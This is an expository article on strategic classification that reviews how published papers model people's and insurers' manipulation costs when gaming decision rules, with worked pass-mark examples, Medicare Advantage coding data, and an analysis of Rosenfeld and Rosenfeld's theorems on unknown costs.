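# Designing incentives against gaming when manipulation costs are unknown

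## How decision rules, gaming and manipulation costs fit together

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people or organisations that can change the data on which the decision rests. A bank uses a credit record to decide whether to lend, and a public insurer uses a list of diagnoses to set a payment. In both cases, those supplying the data have a reason to make it look better. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem under that name, first as a preprint and then as a 2016 conference paper. It opens with the example of a school that could use the number of books in applicants' homes to predict who will succeed, since children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy books that nobody reads.

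Those parents are gaming the rule because they change the data without changing what the data should measure. A student who studies harder changes both. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, calls the second kind of change "improvement", and most decision-makers would like more of it. Gaming and improvement are sometimes hard to distinguish. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, treat preparation courses for the SAT, the American college entrance test, as gaming, although they acknowledge that the courses also teach some of what the test covers.

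In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) give loan approvals, admissions, hiring, insurance and welfare benefits as examples of decisions open to gaming. The decision-maker wants to decide accurately, while the agent wants a favourable decision whether or not they are qualified. Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret can prevent gaming for long, because rules leak, outsiders can work them out from past decisions, and regulators sometimes insist on publication. The theory therefore assumes that everyone can read the rule.

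### The game between decision-maker and agent

Each agent begins with natural features $x$, the data it would show if nothing depended on them. The decision-maker commits to a rule $f$ and publishes it without having seen $x$. The agent reads the rule and submits features $x'$, which may or may not equal $x$, and the decision-maker applies $f$ to whatever arrives. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one side commits in public and the other side then reacts. The agent's reaction is its best response,

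$$x'(f) = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\, u \cdot \mathbf{1}\{f \text{ accepts } x'\} - c(x, x') \,\big],$$

where $u$ is what acceptance is worth to the agent, the bracketed indicator equals 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $c(x,x')$ is the manipulation cost of getting from $x$ to $x'$.

An agent that the rule already accepts does nothing. A rejected agent finds the lowest-cost change to its features that would get it accepted, and makes that change if the cost is below $u$, the gain from acceptance. Otherwise it changes nothing, because a partial change has a cost but no benefit. Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so $u$ is 2. Many later papers set it to 1. The choice is arbitrary because only the ratio of cost to gain affects behaviour.

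The decision-maker's payoff is its accuracy after this response, measured as the share of agents for whom the decision on $x'$ matches the truth about $x$. Hardt and colleagues call the highest share that any rule can reach the strategic maximum. In the standard version, the decision-maker knows $u$ and $c$ but never learns an individual's natural features $x$ and, as Podimata points out, cannot recover them from the submitted features $x'$.

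The formula also assumes that agents know the rule and correctly calculate their best response to it. In practice, decision-makers may withhold the rule, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out, and few loan applicants calculate their best response. The formula therefore best describes agents who have had time and good advice.

### What an agent pays to change its data

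Most papers use a cost function from one of two families. In the distance-based family, cost grows with how far the features move. The simplest member is $c(x,x') = \delta \lVert x' - x \rVert$, where $\delta$ is the cost per unit of distance. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) uses this form with straight-line distance. An agent that values acceptance at $u$ will move at most $u/\delta$, called its reach, because moving further would cost more than it gains.

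A weighted distance can account for some features being easier to change than others. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) follows Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld in measuring distance as $\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x) \rVert$. The diagonal entries of the matrix $\Sigma$ determine how hard each feature is to change relative to the others, and the off-diagonal entries let a change in one feature make another easier or harder to change. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis distance, which is of this type, as the usual choice.

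When a rule uses several features, the decision-maker needs to know how far an agent can push its score, which depends on the rule as well as the agent. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and a rule adds up two features with equal weight. Changing the first feature costs a quarter per unit, changing the second costs 1 per unit, and the costs add. An agent can then raise its score by as much as 4 points by changing the first feature. If the decision-maker cuts that feature's weight to a quarter, the largest possible increase falls to 1 point, but the rule makes less use of a feature that may carry real information. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that in general the largest possible change in score is $u_*\lVert\beta\rVert_{*}$, where $u_*$ is the longest distance an agent is willing to move, $\beta$ is the list of weights, and the second factor (the dual norm) counts a weight more heavily the less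 its feature costs to change.

The separable family works like a price list. Every set of features has a price of its own, whatever the agent started from, and the agent pays the difference:

$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, while going from 100 to 50 costs nothing. Under a distance-based cost, both moves would cost the same. Hardt and colleagues also apply the idea to spam, where the cost of changing a message is lost revenue. A message that spreads malware is worth much less to its sender without the malware link.

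Separable costs reduce the decision-maker's problem to choosing a single cut-off, however many features there are. An agent who wants to be accepted will always choose the lowest-cost accepted features, so a rule affects who gets in only through the cost of those features. The decision-maker can therefore accept everything at or above that cost without changing who gets in. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a cut-off from labelled examples and comes as close as desired to the strategic maximum. For general cost functions, they prove a hardness result instead.

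### A pass mark when everyone has the same known cost

In a simple example, natural test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only agents with 5 or more are qualified. A pass is worth 1 to everyone and each point added by gaming costs 0.5, so everyone has a reach of 2 points, the most they would add to pass. A pass mark of 5 would produce no errors if nobody gamed the test. With gaming, everyone with a natural score between 3 and 5 raises it to 5, and the decision-maker wrongly accepts a fifth of all agents.

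If the decision-maker now raises the mark to 7, an agent with a natural score of 4.9 would need 2.1 more points. These would cost 1.05, more than the pass is worth, so the agent does not manipulate its score and fails. An agent with 5.1 needs only 1.9 points, at a cost of 0.95, and passes. (An agent at exactly 5 breaks even, but a single point has no weight in an even spread.) All qualified agents pass and no unqualified agent does. The fifth of agents with natural scores between 5 and 7 still inflate their scores to exactly 7, so the decision-maker cannot tell a natural 5.2 from a natural 6.8, but it does not need to because both are qualified.

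Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that this works for any linear rule, meaning one that adds up weighted features and accepts above a cut-off, when costs are distance-based and all agents have the same reach. Take the rule that would make the fewest errors on natural features and raise its cut-off by the reach in score. Each agent then gets the decision that the old rule would have given its natural features. The proof goes through three cases, which the test scores illustrate:

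- Agents below 3 could not have gamed the old mark, and the new one is further away.
- Agents between 3 and 5 could have gamed the old mark but fall short of the new one.
- Agents from 5 upward either clear the new mark already or can reach it.

The error rate is therefore the same as it would be without gaming. The proof requires only how much each agent could raise its score, not the full cost function, so this is the quantity a decision-maker lacks when manipulation costs are unknown.

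At a mark of 7, gaming no longer causes errors, but the agents between 5 and 7, two fifths of all the qualified, must spend money or effort to get the acceptance they already deserve. They are the only ones who still game, since the unqualified have given up. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that a qualified agent must bear to be accepted. For the test, the social burden is as follows.

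| Pass mark | Agents wrongly accepted | Social burden (a pass is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.20 |

Raising the mark from 6 to 7 removes as many errors as raising it from 5 to 6, but adds three times as much burden. A mark above 7 would increase both errors and burden. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the naive one also imposes a higher social burden, whenever it takes work to look more qualified and none to look less so. Their real-world example is American credit scoring, where creditworthy people raise their scores by opening credit lines they do not need. They argue that a decision-maker who cares about such people should often settle for an intermediate mark.

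The result also requires all agents to have the same manipulation cost. When costs differ, knowing them is not enough. Hu and colleagues study two groups with different costs, both known to the decision-maker, who must apply the same rule to both groups, as the law usually requires for protected groups. Even the best such rule rejects some qualified members of the high-cost group and accepts some unqualified members of the low-cost group.

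A similar problem arises in Medicare Advantage, the part of American public health insurance for older people that private plans run. The government pays a plan more for an enrollee with more recorded diagnoses, and plans record more of them than traditional Medicare does for similar patients. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that this extra coding will raise plans' risk scores by about 10% in 2026. The government cuts every plan's scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law allows, and the remaining excess adds a projected $22 billion to payments. In 2024, 16% of enrollees were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the correction, while eight organisations coded on average more than 20% above traditional Medicare, so no single correction can fit every plan. Some of the extra coding is thorough record-keeping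 rather than gaming, and MedPAC acknowledges that it often cannot separate the causes using the available data. MedPAC's figures are also disputed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* reports criticism of the commission's methods and competing estimates from the leaders of the agency that runs Medicare.

### Four meanings of "unknown cost"

Chang and co-authors wrote in December 2024 that designing incentives against gaming is "infeasible" when manipulation costs are unknown. The claim's plausibility depends on what the decision-maker does not know, and researchers use "unknown" for at least four situations.

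In the mildest case, all agents share the same cost, but the decision-maker doesn't know its level. On the test, everyone has the same reach, but it might be 1 or 3 instead of 2. The right pass mark is still 5 plus the reach, so a perfect rule exists, and the decision-maker is missing only one number needed to set it. With many features, the decision-maker is missing at least one cost number per feature. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study this version. They have the decision-maker specify an uncertainty set, which contains every cost function it considers possible, and look for the rule with the best worst-case result over that set.

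Costs may instead differ between agents, in a setting where the decision-maker knows the distribution of costs but not each agent's cost. For example, it knows what share of test-takers can gain one point by gaming and what share can gain three, but it can't tell which kind of test-taker produced a score of 7. Because the possible gain varies, no single pass mark equals 5 plus everyone's gain, so there may be no perfect rule even though the distribution is known. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, an economic analysis of gaming, Frankel and Kartik (2019) conclude that a decision-maker should commit to relying on manipulable data less than it otherwise would.

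A decision-maker may not know the distribution either. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) goes furthest in dropping this assumption. Agents arrive one at a time with hidden features and hidden costs, and they need not come from a stable population; an adversary may even choose them. The decision-maker sees the features each agent submits and, afterwards, whether that agent was qualified. Dong and colleagues still require every cost function to satisfy certain mathematical conditions, which squared Mahalanobis distances do, and they assume that only unqualified agents game.

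Finally, manipulation costs can change over time, sometimes for reasons outside the rule, so last year's correct figure can be wrong today. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some users a tool that writes a cover letter for a specific job posting in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after this, and that employers relied more on workers' past records on the platform. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Neither study tests the Stackelberg model, because these employers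 never published a rule, but both concern a manipulation cost that fell within months.

In other cases, the decision rule changes manipulation costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti and colleagues build their model on this example. A university can observe what this year's applicants pay to meet its criteria, but it must choose those criteria before it knows how they will change what next year's applicants pay.

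## What published papers assume about manipulation costs

The claim that unknown manipulation costs make incentive design infeasible comes from a paper about a different problem. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) try to identify the health insurers most inclined to report diagnoses that their enrollees do not have, so that auditors know where to start. They end a paragraph on earlier work by contrasting this aim with "designing incentives to mitigate strategic behavior, which is infeasible under unknown manipulation costs", but they give no proof or source for the infeasibility. They then prove results about how much past records reveal about an insurer's willingness to game, rather than about what a well-designed rule could achieve.

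They have good reasons to think that costs are often unknown. Medicare rarely penalises insurers for exaggerating diagnoses, so it is hard to estimate what an insurer risks by doing so. Insurers with different owners and patients may also face different costs. But the claim also needs an argument that a rule can't be designed without knowing the costs, and none is given.

The rest of the paragraph makes the step look doubtful. In the sentence just before the clause, Chang and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with assuming unknown and differing costs, and Dong and colleagues design decision rules for that situation. Chang and colleagues also cite nine papers as assuming that costs are known, can be estimated or are the same for everyone. One of the nine has "unknown user manipulations" in its title. According to Podimata, agents in another of the nine, by Sundaram and colleagues, value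 acceptance by different amounts, which the decision-maker does not know. Only the ratio of cost to gain affects behaviour, so this works much like unknown costs that differ between agents.

The paragraph does describe the field's default fairly, though. In Remark 2.1 of the 2025 survey, Podimata says that value and cost functions are generally assumed to be known. The default model also gives every agent the same utility function, which Podimata calls often unrealistic. Podimata also mentions "a couple of works" in restricted settings that do not require knowing the cost per unit of distance. The survey later covers three more papers in which the decision-maker knows a family of possible manipulation patterns but not which one is true.

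A paper's own definitions are a safer guide to its assumptions than other papers' descriptions of them, which are not always reliable. Podimata describes the agents in Dong and colleagues' model as a homogeneous population, whereas Hu and colleagues describe the same agents as having individual costs that the decision-maker does not know.

### One cost for everyone, known in advance

Hardt and colleagues define two versions of their game. In the first, the decision-maker knows the distribution of features, who is qualified, and the cost function. In the second, which is meant to be more realistic, it has to learn about the population from labelled examples, but it still knows the cost function. Their algorithm takes a description of that function as an input.

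"Strategic Classification" (Hardt et al., 2016) acknowledges that no cost model is perfectly realistic and tests its method with costs that are deliberately somewhat wrong. On data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network with a spam problem, the method still does better than a standard classifier.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, repeated the experiment and found the method more fragile. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm assumed a linear cost, while the simulated spammers faced a mixture of that cost and one that grew with the square of the distance. A standard classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed and about 54% when spammers did, where chance was 50%. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when the squared part was close to zero, but fell quickly to 50% as that part grew. A method that used the correct mixture got back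 to about 80% once the squared part made up at least a fifth of the cost. Much of the fragility comes from the linear cost, which makes some moves free, so anyone can pass the classifier at no cost if its rule is even slightly misaligned with the cost function.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's basic model also assumes that the cost of manipulation is known. They say that researchers make this assumption for "mathematical tractability" and that nobody understands well what happens when it fails. In one of their simulations, the decision-maker believes that manipulation costs four times as much as it does. Because the cost grows with the square of the distance, agents can move twice as far as expected. A rule based on the wrong estimate classified 74% of agents correctly, compared with nearly 100% for a rule based on the true cost. A rule designed for the worst case over a range of costs around the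 estimate reached 91%. That range included the true cost, but a real decision-maker could not be sure that their range did.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) is one of the nine papers on Chang and colleagues' list, but it does not assume a known cost function. It states that the decision-maker does not know the agents' utility. The decision-maker does know a limit $\delta$, the same for every agent, on how far an agent can move.

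Their method uses $\delta$ to work out how some filters would have performed without trying them. When a spammer submits a message, the original message must lie within $\delta$ of it, so whatever the spammer would have sent under a different filter lies within $2\delta$ of the submitted message. If a filter would classify everything in that region the same way, as all spam or all acceptable, the decision-maker knows how it would have classified the spammer's message. The decision-maker must know $\delta$ to draw this region.

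### Differing costs and graphs of possible moves

Hu and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows both groups' manipulation costs, the distribution of features, and the true standard for being qualified. They explain that knowing the true standard is a simplification and that their overall results still hold when the decision-maker has to estimate from samples.

The test from the previous section shows why their decision-maker makes errors even with full information. Natural scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 10, and agents with 5 or more are qualified. This time half the agents have low costs and can add 3 points, and the other half have high costs and can add only 1.

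| Pass mark | Low-cost agents wrongly accepted | High-cost agents wrongly rejected | Errors among all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% | 10% |

No single mark gets the error rate below 10%, and the decision-maker can only choose which group gets the wrong decisions. Setting the mark at 8 for low-cost agents and 6 for high-cost agents would remove every error, but it would treat the groups differently.

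Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the high-cost group's expenses, a natural remedy, can leave both groups worse off. This happens when the decision-maker's best rule after the subsidy harms both groups and benefits only the decision-maker.

Milli and colleagues also study groups that differ in how easily they can adapt. They find that the social burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. The institution in their model can calculate each person's best response, so it has to know the costs. But their trade-off between accuracy and burden holds however much work it takes to look more qualified, as long as it takes some. An institution that knew only that it takes some work could be sure that a higher cut-off never reduces the burden on qualified people. It could not find the most accurate cut-off, because that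 depends on how much people can improve their apparent qualifications.

Some theorists list the moves an agent can make instead of assigning costs to them. In a manipulation graph, each node is a set of features and each edge is a possible move. Podimata describes two papers that assume the decision-maker knows which moves are possible. Zhang and Conitzer (2021) show that ordinary learning, which ignores incentives, does badly in this setting. Their alternative treats each submission as if it came from the worst natural features that could have produced it. Lechner and Urner (2022) count an error when the rule is wrong about an agent's natural features, and also whenever a rejected agent could move to an accepted node.

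A graph can give agents with different features different options, which is harder to do with a single distance. But agents who start at the same node have the same options, so a rich applicant and a poor one with identical records can make the same moves unless wealth is one of the features.

### Four papers from 2026

Papers still commonly assume that manipulation costs are known. Four papers from 2026 keep some version of this assumption but change another part of the standard model.

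In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the decision-maker publish several possible rules without saying which one it will use. For example, a firm might announce that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) choose the pass mark at random. With a fixed mark, an applicant who can just reach it puts in a lot of effort to pass, while an almost identical applicant who can't quite reach it makes no effort and fails. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) allow for agents who become better qualified when they change their features. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) ask when a decision-maker can learn a good rule from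 a limited number of examples.

| Paper | Form of the manipulation cost | Does it differ between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Hikri and Rosenfeld | Mostly straight-line distance times a constant | No |
| Zuo and Khalili | Rises with the gain in apparent qualification | No, except between groups in an extension |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | A price per unit for raising each feature; lowering is free | No |
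| Filmus and colleagues | A set of features that the agent can move to | Only if their natural features differ |

Zuo and Khalili list the cost function and the weight that people give it among the inputs to their algorithm. Their extension gives each group its own cost function and its own rule, which avoids the errors that Hu and colleagues trace to using one rule for everyone. Hikri and Rosenfeld's method needs the cost to compute how users respond to a set of possible rules. Filmus and colleagues take the possible moves as given, and describe a cost that is the same for everyone as one of the simple, well-studied settings in which basic questions are still open.

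Four papers are too few to show how common the assumption that costs are known is, and other recent work does not make it. Hikri and Rosenfeld themselves cite a line of research on unknown costs, and Alhanouti and colleagues' 2026 paper is about cost uncertainty. The assumption seems to be a default for researchers who are mainly studying something else.

### What researchers gain from the assumption

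One benefit is that the decision-maker can calculate the best rule. Shrivastava and colleagues give a particularly simple formula for the standard case, in which gaming does not change anyone's qualifications. Suppose a rule gives feature $j$ the weight $w_j$ and accepts scores of at least $b$, raising feature $j$ costs $\alpha_j$ per unit, and acceptance is worth $\beta$. The raised cut-off that undoes the effect of gaming is then

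$$b_s = b + \beta \max_j \frac{w_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

The ratio $w_j/\alpha_j$ is the number of points an agent gains per unit of cost by changing feature $j$. Agents put all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio, so the formula depends only on that feature.

In the previous section's example of two equally weighted features with prices of 0.25 and 1, the ratios of weight to price are 4 and 1, so the cut-off should rise by 4 points. If the first price is really 0.5, agents can gain only 2 points. A decision-maker who has raised the cut-off by 4 will then reject every agent whose natural score exceeds the old cut-off by less than 2 points, although the old rule would have accepted them. A similar mistake about the second price would do no harm, because if that price were 0.5 instead of 1, its ratio would be 2, still below 4. The decision-maker therefore needs to know which feature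 has the highest ratio and what that ratio is, but not every price.

Assuming that costs are known also provides a baseline. Hardt and colleagues introduce the full-information version of their game as a reference point for how well a decision-maker could hope to do. Researchers who study unknown costs need one too. For example, the 74% and 91% in Levanon and Rosenfeld's simulation would be hard to interpret without the result of nearly 100% for a decision-maker who knows the true cost.

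### Problems that remain when costs are known

Even when the costs are known, a good rule can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a finite population $X$, computing the strategic maximum to within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ is NP-hard for any constant $\eta > 0$. For a million possible agents and $\eta = 1/2$, that margin is a tenth of a percentage point. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the size of the population. The result holds even when every member of the population is equally likely to appear, the decision-maker already knows who is qualified, and the cost function is a metric, which means that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route.

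The problem is hard because accepting one set of features also means accepting everyone who can reach it through manipulation. When costs follow no simple pattern, these side effects overlap, and Hardt and colleagues use the overlaps to encode 3SAT, a logic problem that is itself NP-hard. The theorem covers worst cases. Because its margin shrinks as the population grows, it does not rule out an efficient method that always comes within, say, 5 percentage points of the best possible accuracy.

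Many cost functions fall between this case and the separable ones, for which Hardt and colleagues have an efficient algorithm. They show that any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of $k$ separable cost functions, for some $k$. They extend their algorithm to these minimums, but its running time on $m$ examples grows like $m^k$. With 1,000 examples, that means about a million steps for $k = 2$ and $10^{15}$ for $k = 5$.

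Filmus and colleagues find that the number of examples needed, rather than computing time, can also be an obstacle. They construct a family of rules that is easy to learn when nobody games but impossible to learn when everyone can move by the same small distance. A simplified version has one rule for each subset of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Each rule accepts a single point slightly above each number in its subset and rejects everything else. The gap between number and point is different for each subset, so no two rules accept the same point, and one accepted example identifies the rule.

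If every agent can now move by up to a third, an agent standing exactly a third above one of the numbers can reach an accepted point only if that number belongs to the rule's subset. Since there is a rule for every subset, $n$ such agents, each above a different number, can have any pattern of acceptances and rejections, and the outcomes for some of them can't be used to predict the others. The full construction includes such a group of agents for every $n$, so no fixed number of examples is enough to learn the right rule.

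No bank would use such rules, and Filmus and colleagues also show that learning remains possible with more ordinary ones, as long as formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the possible moves. Linear rules and the usual distances meet this condition.

### What "infeasible" could mean

Taken literally, the clause in Chang and colleagues' paper is false, because a rule that ignores every feature agents can change gives nobody a reason to game, whatever the costs are. Such a rule may be very inaccurate, and Chang and colleagues presumably had something better in mind. Whether something better is feasible depends on what the decision-maker wants to achieve and what it is allowed to do.

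A decision-maker that chooses one rule before seeing any agent respond may be able to get some guarantees about how well the rule will work but not others. The 91% rule in Levanon and Rosenfeld's simulation was designed to limit the damage across an uncertainty set, which is a much lower standard than matching the best rule for the true cost.

A decision-maker that can revise its rule can learn about agents' manipulation costs from how they respond. It still matters whether it can learn a good rule by trial and how many people it misjudges along the way. An email provider can adjust its spam filter every day, so a few early mistakes are not much of a concern. A university admits students once a year, and the applicants it wrongly rejects have to go elsewhere.

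It may also be possible to measure costs that are initially unknown. Chang and colleagues' summary of the literature allows for costs that researchers can estimate. This is easier with an experiment that varies what agents gain from gaming than with past records alone. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, past records can be used to rank insurers by their willingness to game but not to measure that willingness exactly.

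The most demanding goal is to stop gaming altogether. Accurate decisions do not require this. In the previous section's test, the pass mark of 7 removed every error without ending the gaming. Penalties could deter the rest if the decision-maker can detect it. Hikri and Rosenfeld point out that a decision-maker with complete freedom over what it discloses could announce that it will use either a certain rule or its exact opposite. No set of features satisfies both, so agents who prepare for the worst case have no reason to change anything, however easy gaming is. They do not recommend this, since it may not give the most accurate decisions, and in their model a regulator limits how vague the decision-maker can be.

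## Proofs about a rule that must be set once

A decision-maker that can set its rule only once can't learn from how agents respond, so it must rely on its existing beliefs about manipulation costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give the examples of financial regulation, where trying successive rules may be too costly or impossible, and educational testing, where experiments may be unethical. They presented their theorems at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, five months before Chang and colleagues called incentive design under unknown costs infeasible. Their theorems are a natural place to look for a proof of that claim, if one exists.

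### Guessing the reach

In the earlier test example, natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, agents are qualified at 5 or more, and the true reach is 2 points. A decision-maker who believes the reach is 0.5 sets the pass mark at 5.5. Everyone with a natural score of at least 3.5 can reach that mark, so the rule wrongly accepts the agents between 3.5 and 5, who are 15% of the total. A mark of 7 would have produced no errors. Even this poor guess is better than ignoring gaming altogether, since a mark of 5 would have wrongly accepted 20%.

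Assuming, as a precaution, that gaming is easier than it is also leads to wrong decisions. Suppose the decision-maker assumes a reach of 3.5 and sets the mark at 8.5. The rule then wrongly rejects qualified agents with natural scores between 5 and 6.5, again 15% of the total, because they cannot add enough points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that caution fails here because some gaming helps the decision-maker. A raised mark gives the right decisions only if qualified agents just above the old border game their way over the new one.

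On this test, every tenth of a point by which the guess is wrong adds one percentage point of error, which a decision-maker could accept. The increase is this small because the scores are evenly spread. In other populations, the same wrong guess can add far more error.

### How far a score can move

With several features, the reach in score depends on the cost matrix $\Sigma$, which sets how hard each feature is to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld write the cost of a move $\delta = x' - x$ as $\phi(\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}\delta \rVert)$, where $\phi$ is any function that never decreases. It could be a logarithm, for example, if the first steps cost the most. Let $u_*$ be the largest value of the norm at which the cost still doesn't exceed the gain from acceptance. An agent facing a linear rule with weights $\beta$ can then raise its score by at most

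$$\max_{\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}\delta \rVert \le u_*} \beta^\top \delta \;=\; u_* \lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\beta \rVert_* \;=\; u_* \lVert \beta \rVert_{*,\Sigma}.$$

The first equality comes from measuring moves by their cost. If $v = \Sigma^{1/2}\delta$, the agent can choose any $v$ of length up to $u_*$, and each $v$ adds $\beta^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} v$ to the score. The dual norm is defined as the largest value of this product over all $v$ of length 1.

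Suppose distance is straight-line, $u_*$ is 1, and a rule gives two features a weight of 1 each. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are 0.04 and 1, so a unit of the first feature costs 0.2 and a unit of the second costs 1. The largest possible gain in score is $\sqrt{1/0.04 + 1/1}$, or about 5.1 points, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature.

### A bad population for every mistake

Theorem 3.1 concerns any two costs with different matrices and any share $p$ between 0 and one half. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that some population exists for which each cost has a linear rule that makes no errors, and yet:

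- every rule that is perfect under the first cost gets a share $p$ of agents wrong under the second;
- every rule that is perfect under the second cost gets a share $1-p$ wrong under the first.

(The published version has a slip in the last clause, where it names the second cost twice. The proof makes the intended meaning clear.)

A version of the test shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all agents have a natural score of 4.75 and are unqualified, while the other half have 5.25 and are qualified. If the reach is 0.5, any mark between 5.25 and 5.75 separates them perfectly. If the reach is 2, the mark has to lie between 6.75 and 7.25. A decision-maker who assumes a reach of 0.5 and sets the mark at 5.5 will accept everyone if the reach is really 2. One who sets it at 7 will accept nobody if the reach is really 0.5. Either way, half the decisions are wrong, which is no better than chance.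 If only 1% of agents were qualified, the worst-case error rate would be 1% with a mark of 7 and 99% with a mark of 5.5.

The full proof places the qualified and unqualified agents on two parallel planes in the space of features. Only one set of relative weights separates the planes without error, so the decision-maker can choose only the cut-off. The planes are closer together than the difference between what agents can add to their scores under the two costs, so no cut-off works for both costs.

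In this proof, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix the mistake first and then choose a population to suit it. If the decision-maker guessed a reach of 1.99 instead of 2, the construction would need every agent to have a natural score within 0.005 of the border. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that a nearly correct cost estimate will produce a nearly correct rule, whoever applies. It doesn't show that such a failure is likely in a population that wasn't chosen to cause it.

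### Two ordinary classes

Theorem 3.2 deals with a much more ordinary population. Qualified and unqualified agents are equally common, and the features of each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The class centres are at $\mu_0$ and $-\mu_0$. Without gaming, the best rule cuts halfway between the centres. A decision-maker who knows the cost raises the cut-off by what agents can add to their scores and gets the same error rate as before. One who assumes a matrix $\hat\Sigma$ when the truth is $\Sigma$ raises it by the wrong amount, and the effective border ends up a distance

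$$\epsilon = \frac{u_*\,\big|\,\lVert\mu_0\rVert_{*,\hat\Sigma} - \lVert\mu_0\rVert_{*,\Sigma}\,\big|}{\lVert\mu_0\rVert}$$

from the halfway point. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the mistake adds an error of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right) - \frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu_0\rVert-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu_0\rVert+\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

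Suppose the centres are 4 standard deviations apart, so each is 2 from the halfway point. The best rule then misclassifies 2.3% of agents. The formula gives the following results.

| Response error $\epsilon$ (standard deviations) | Added error (percentage points) | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 46.6 | 48.9% |

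Small response errors do very little harm, and halving one cuts the harm to about a quarter. The best border lies where the two classes are equally common, so moving it slightly adds about as many correct decisions about one class as wrong decisions about the other.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld nevertheless conclude that a slightly wrong cost can be very harmful, because a small mistake about the matrix can cause a large response error. The gain in score depends on the inverse of $\Sigma$, so mistakes about the direction with the lowest cost matter most. In the example with entries of 0.04 and 1, if the first entry is really 0.03, the largest possible gain rises from 5.1 points to 5.9. The same mistake of 0.01 in the second entry changes the gain by only a thousandth of a point. A 25% mistake in the second entry, proportionally as large as the one in the first, would change the gain by 0.03 points.

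They also plot the formula for populations with more and more features. In the most striking case, the added error climbs towards one half even though the decision-maker knows every entry of the matrix to within one part in ten billion. But a mistake that small can matter only if gaming costs almost nothing in some direction. For it to add 25 percentage points of error, agents would need to be able to move about 20 billion times the distance from a class centre to the halfway point. Few decision-makers would put any weight on such a feature. The rule in the theorem does so because it treats the assumed cost as certain, and if the cost were certain, a higher cut-off would exactly cancel any amount of gaming.

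### Guarantees for a particular population

A decision-maker who knows its population can do better than Theorem 3.1 suggests. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) bound the loss of a decision-maker who uses the wrong manipulation graph. They use the stricter loss, which also counts a rejected agent who could move to an accepted node. A rule's true loss is at most the sum of its error rate on natural features, the share of rejected agents who could game it under the assumed graph, and a distance between the assumed graph and the true one.

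The distance between two graphs is the largest share of agents, across all the rules the decision-maker might choose, who could game a rule under one graph but not under the other. With evenly spread scores, reaches of 0.5 and 2 are 15% apart, because for any mark they differ only for agents who are between 0.5 and 2 points short. In the population with scores of 4.75 and 5.25, nobody can get to a mark of 6.5 with a reach of 0.5, but everybody can with a reach of 2. The distance is then 100%, and the bound is useless. The same mistake about costs can therefore be tolerable in one population and disastrous in another, depending on how many agents are near the border.

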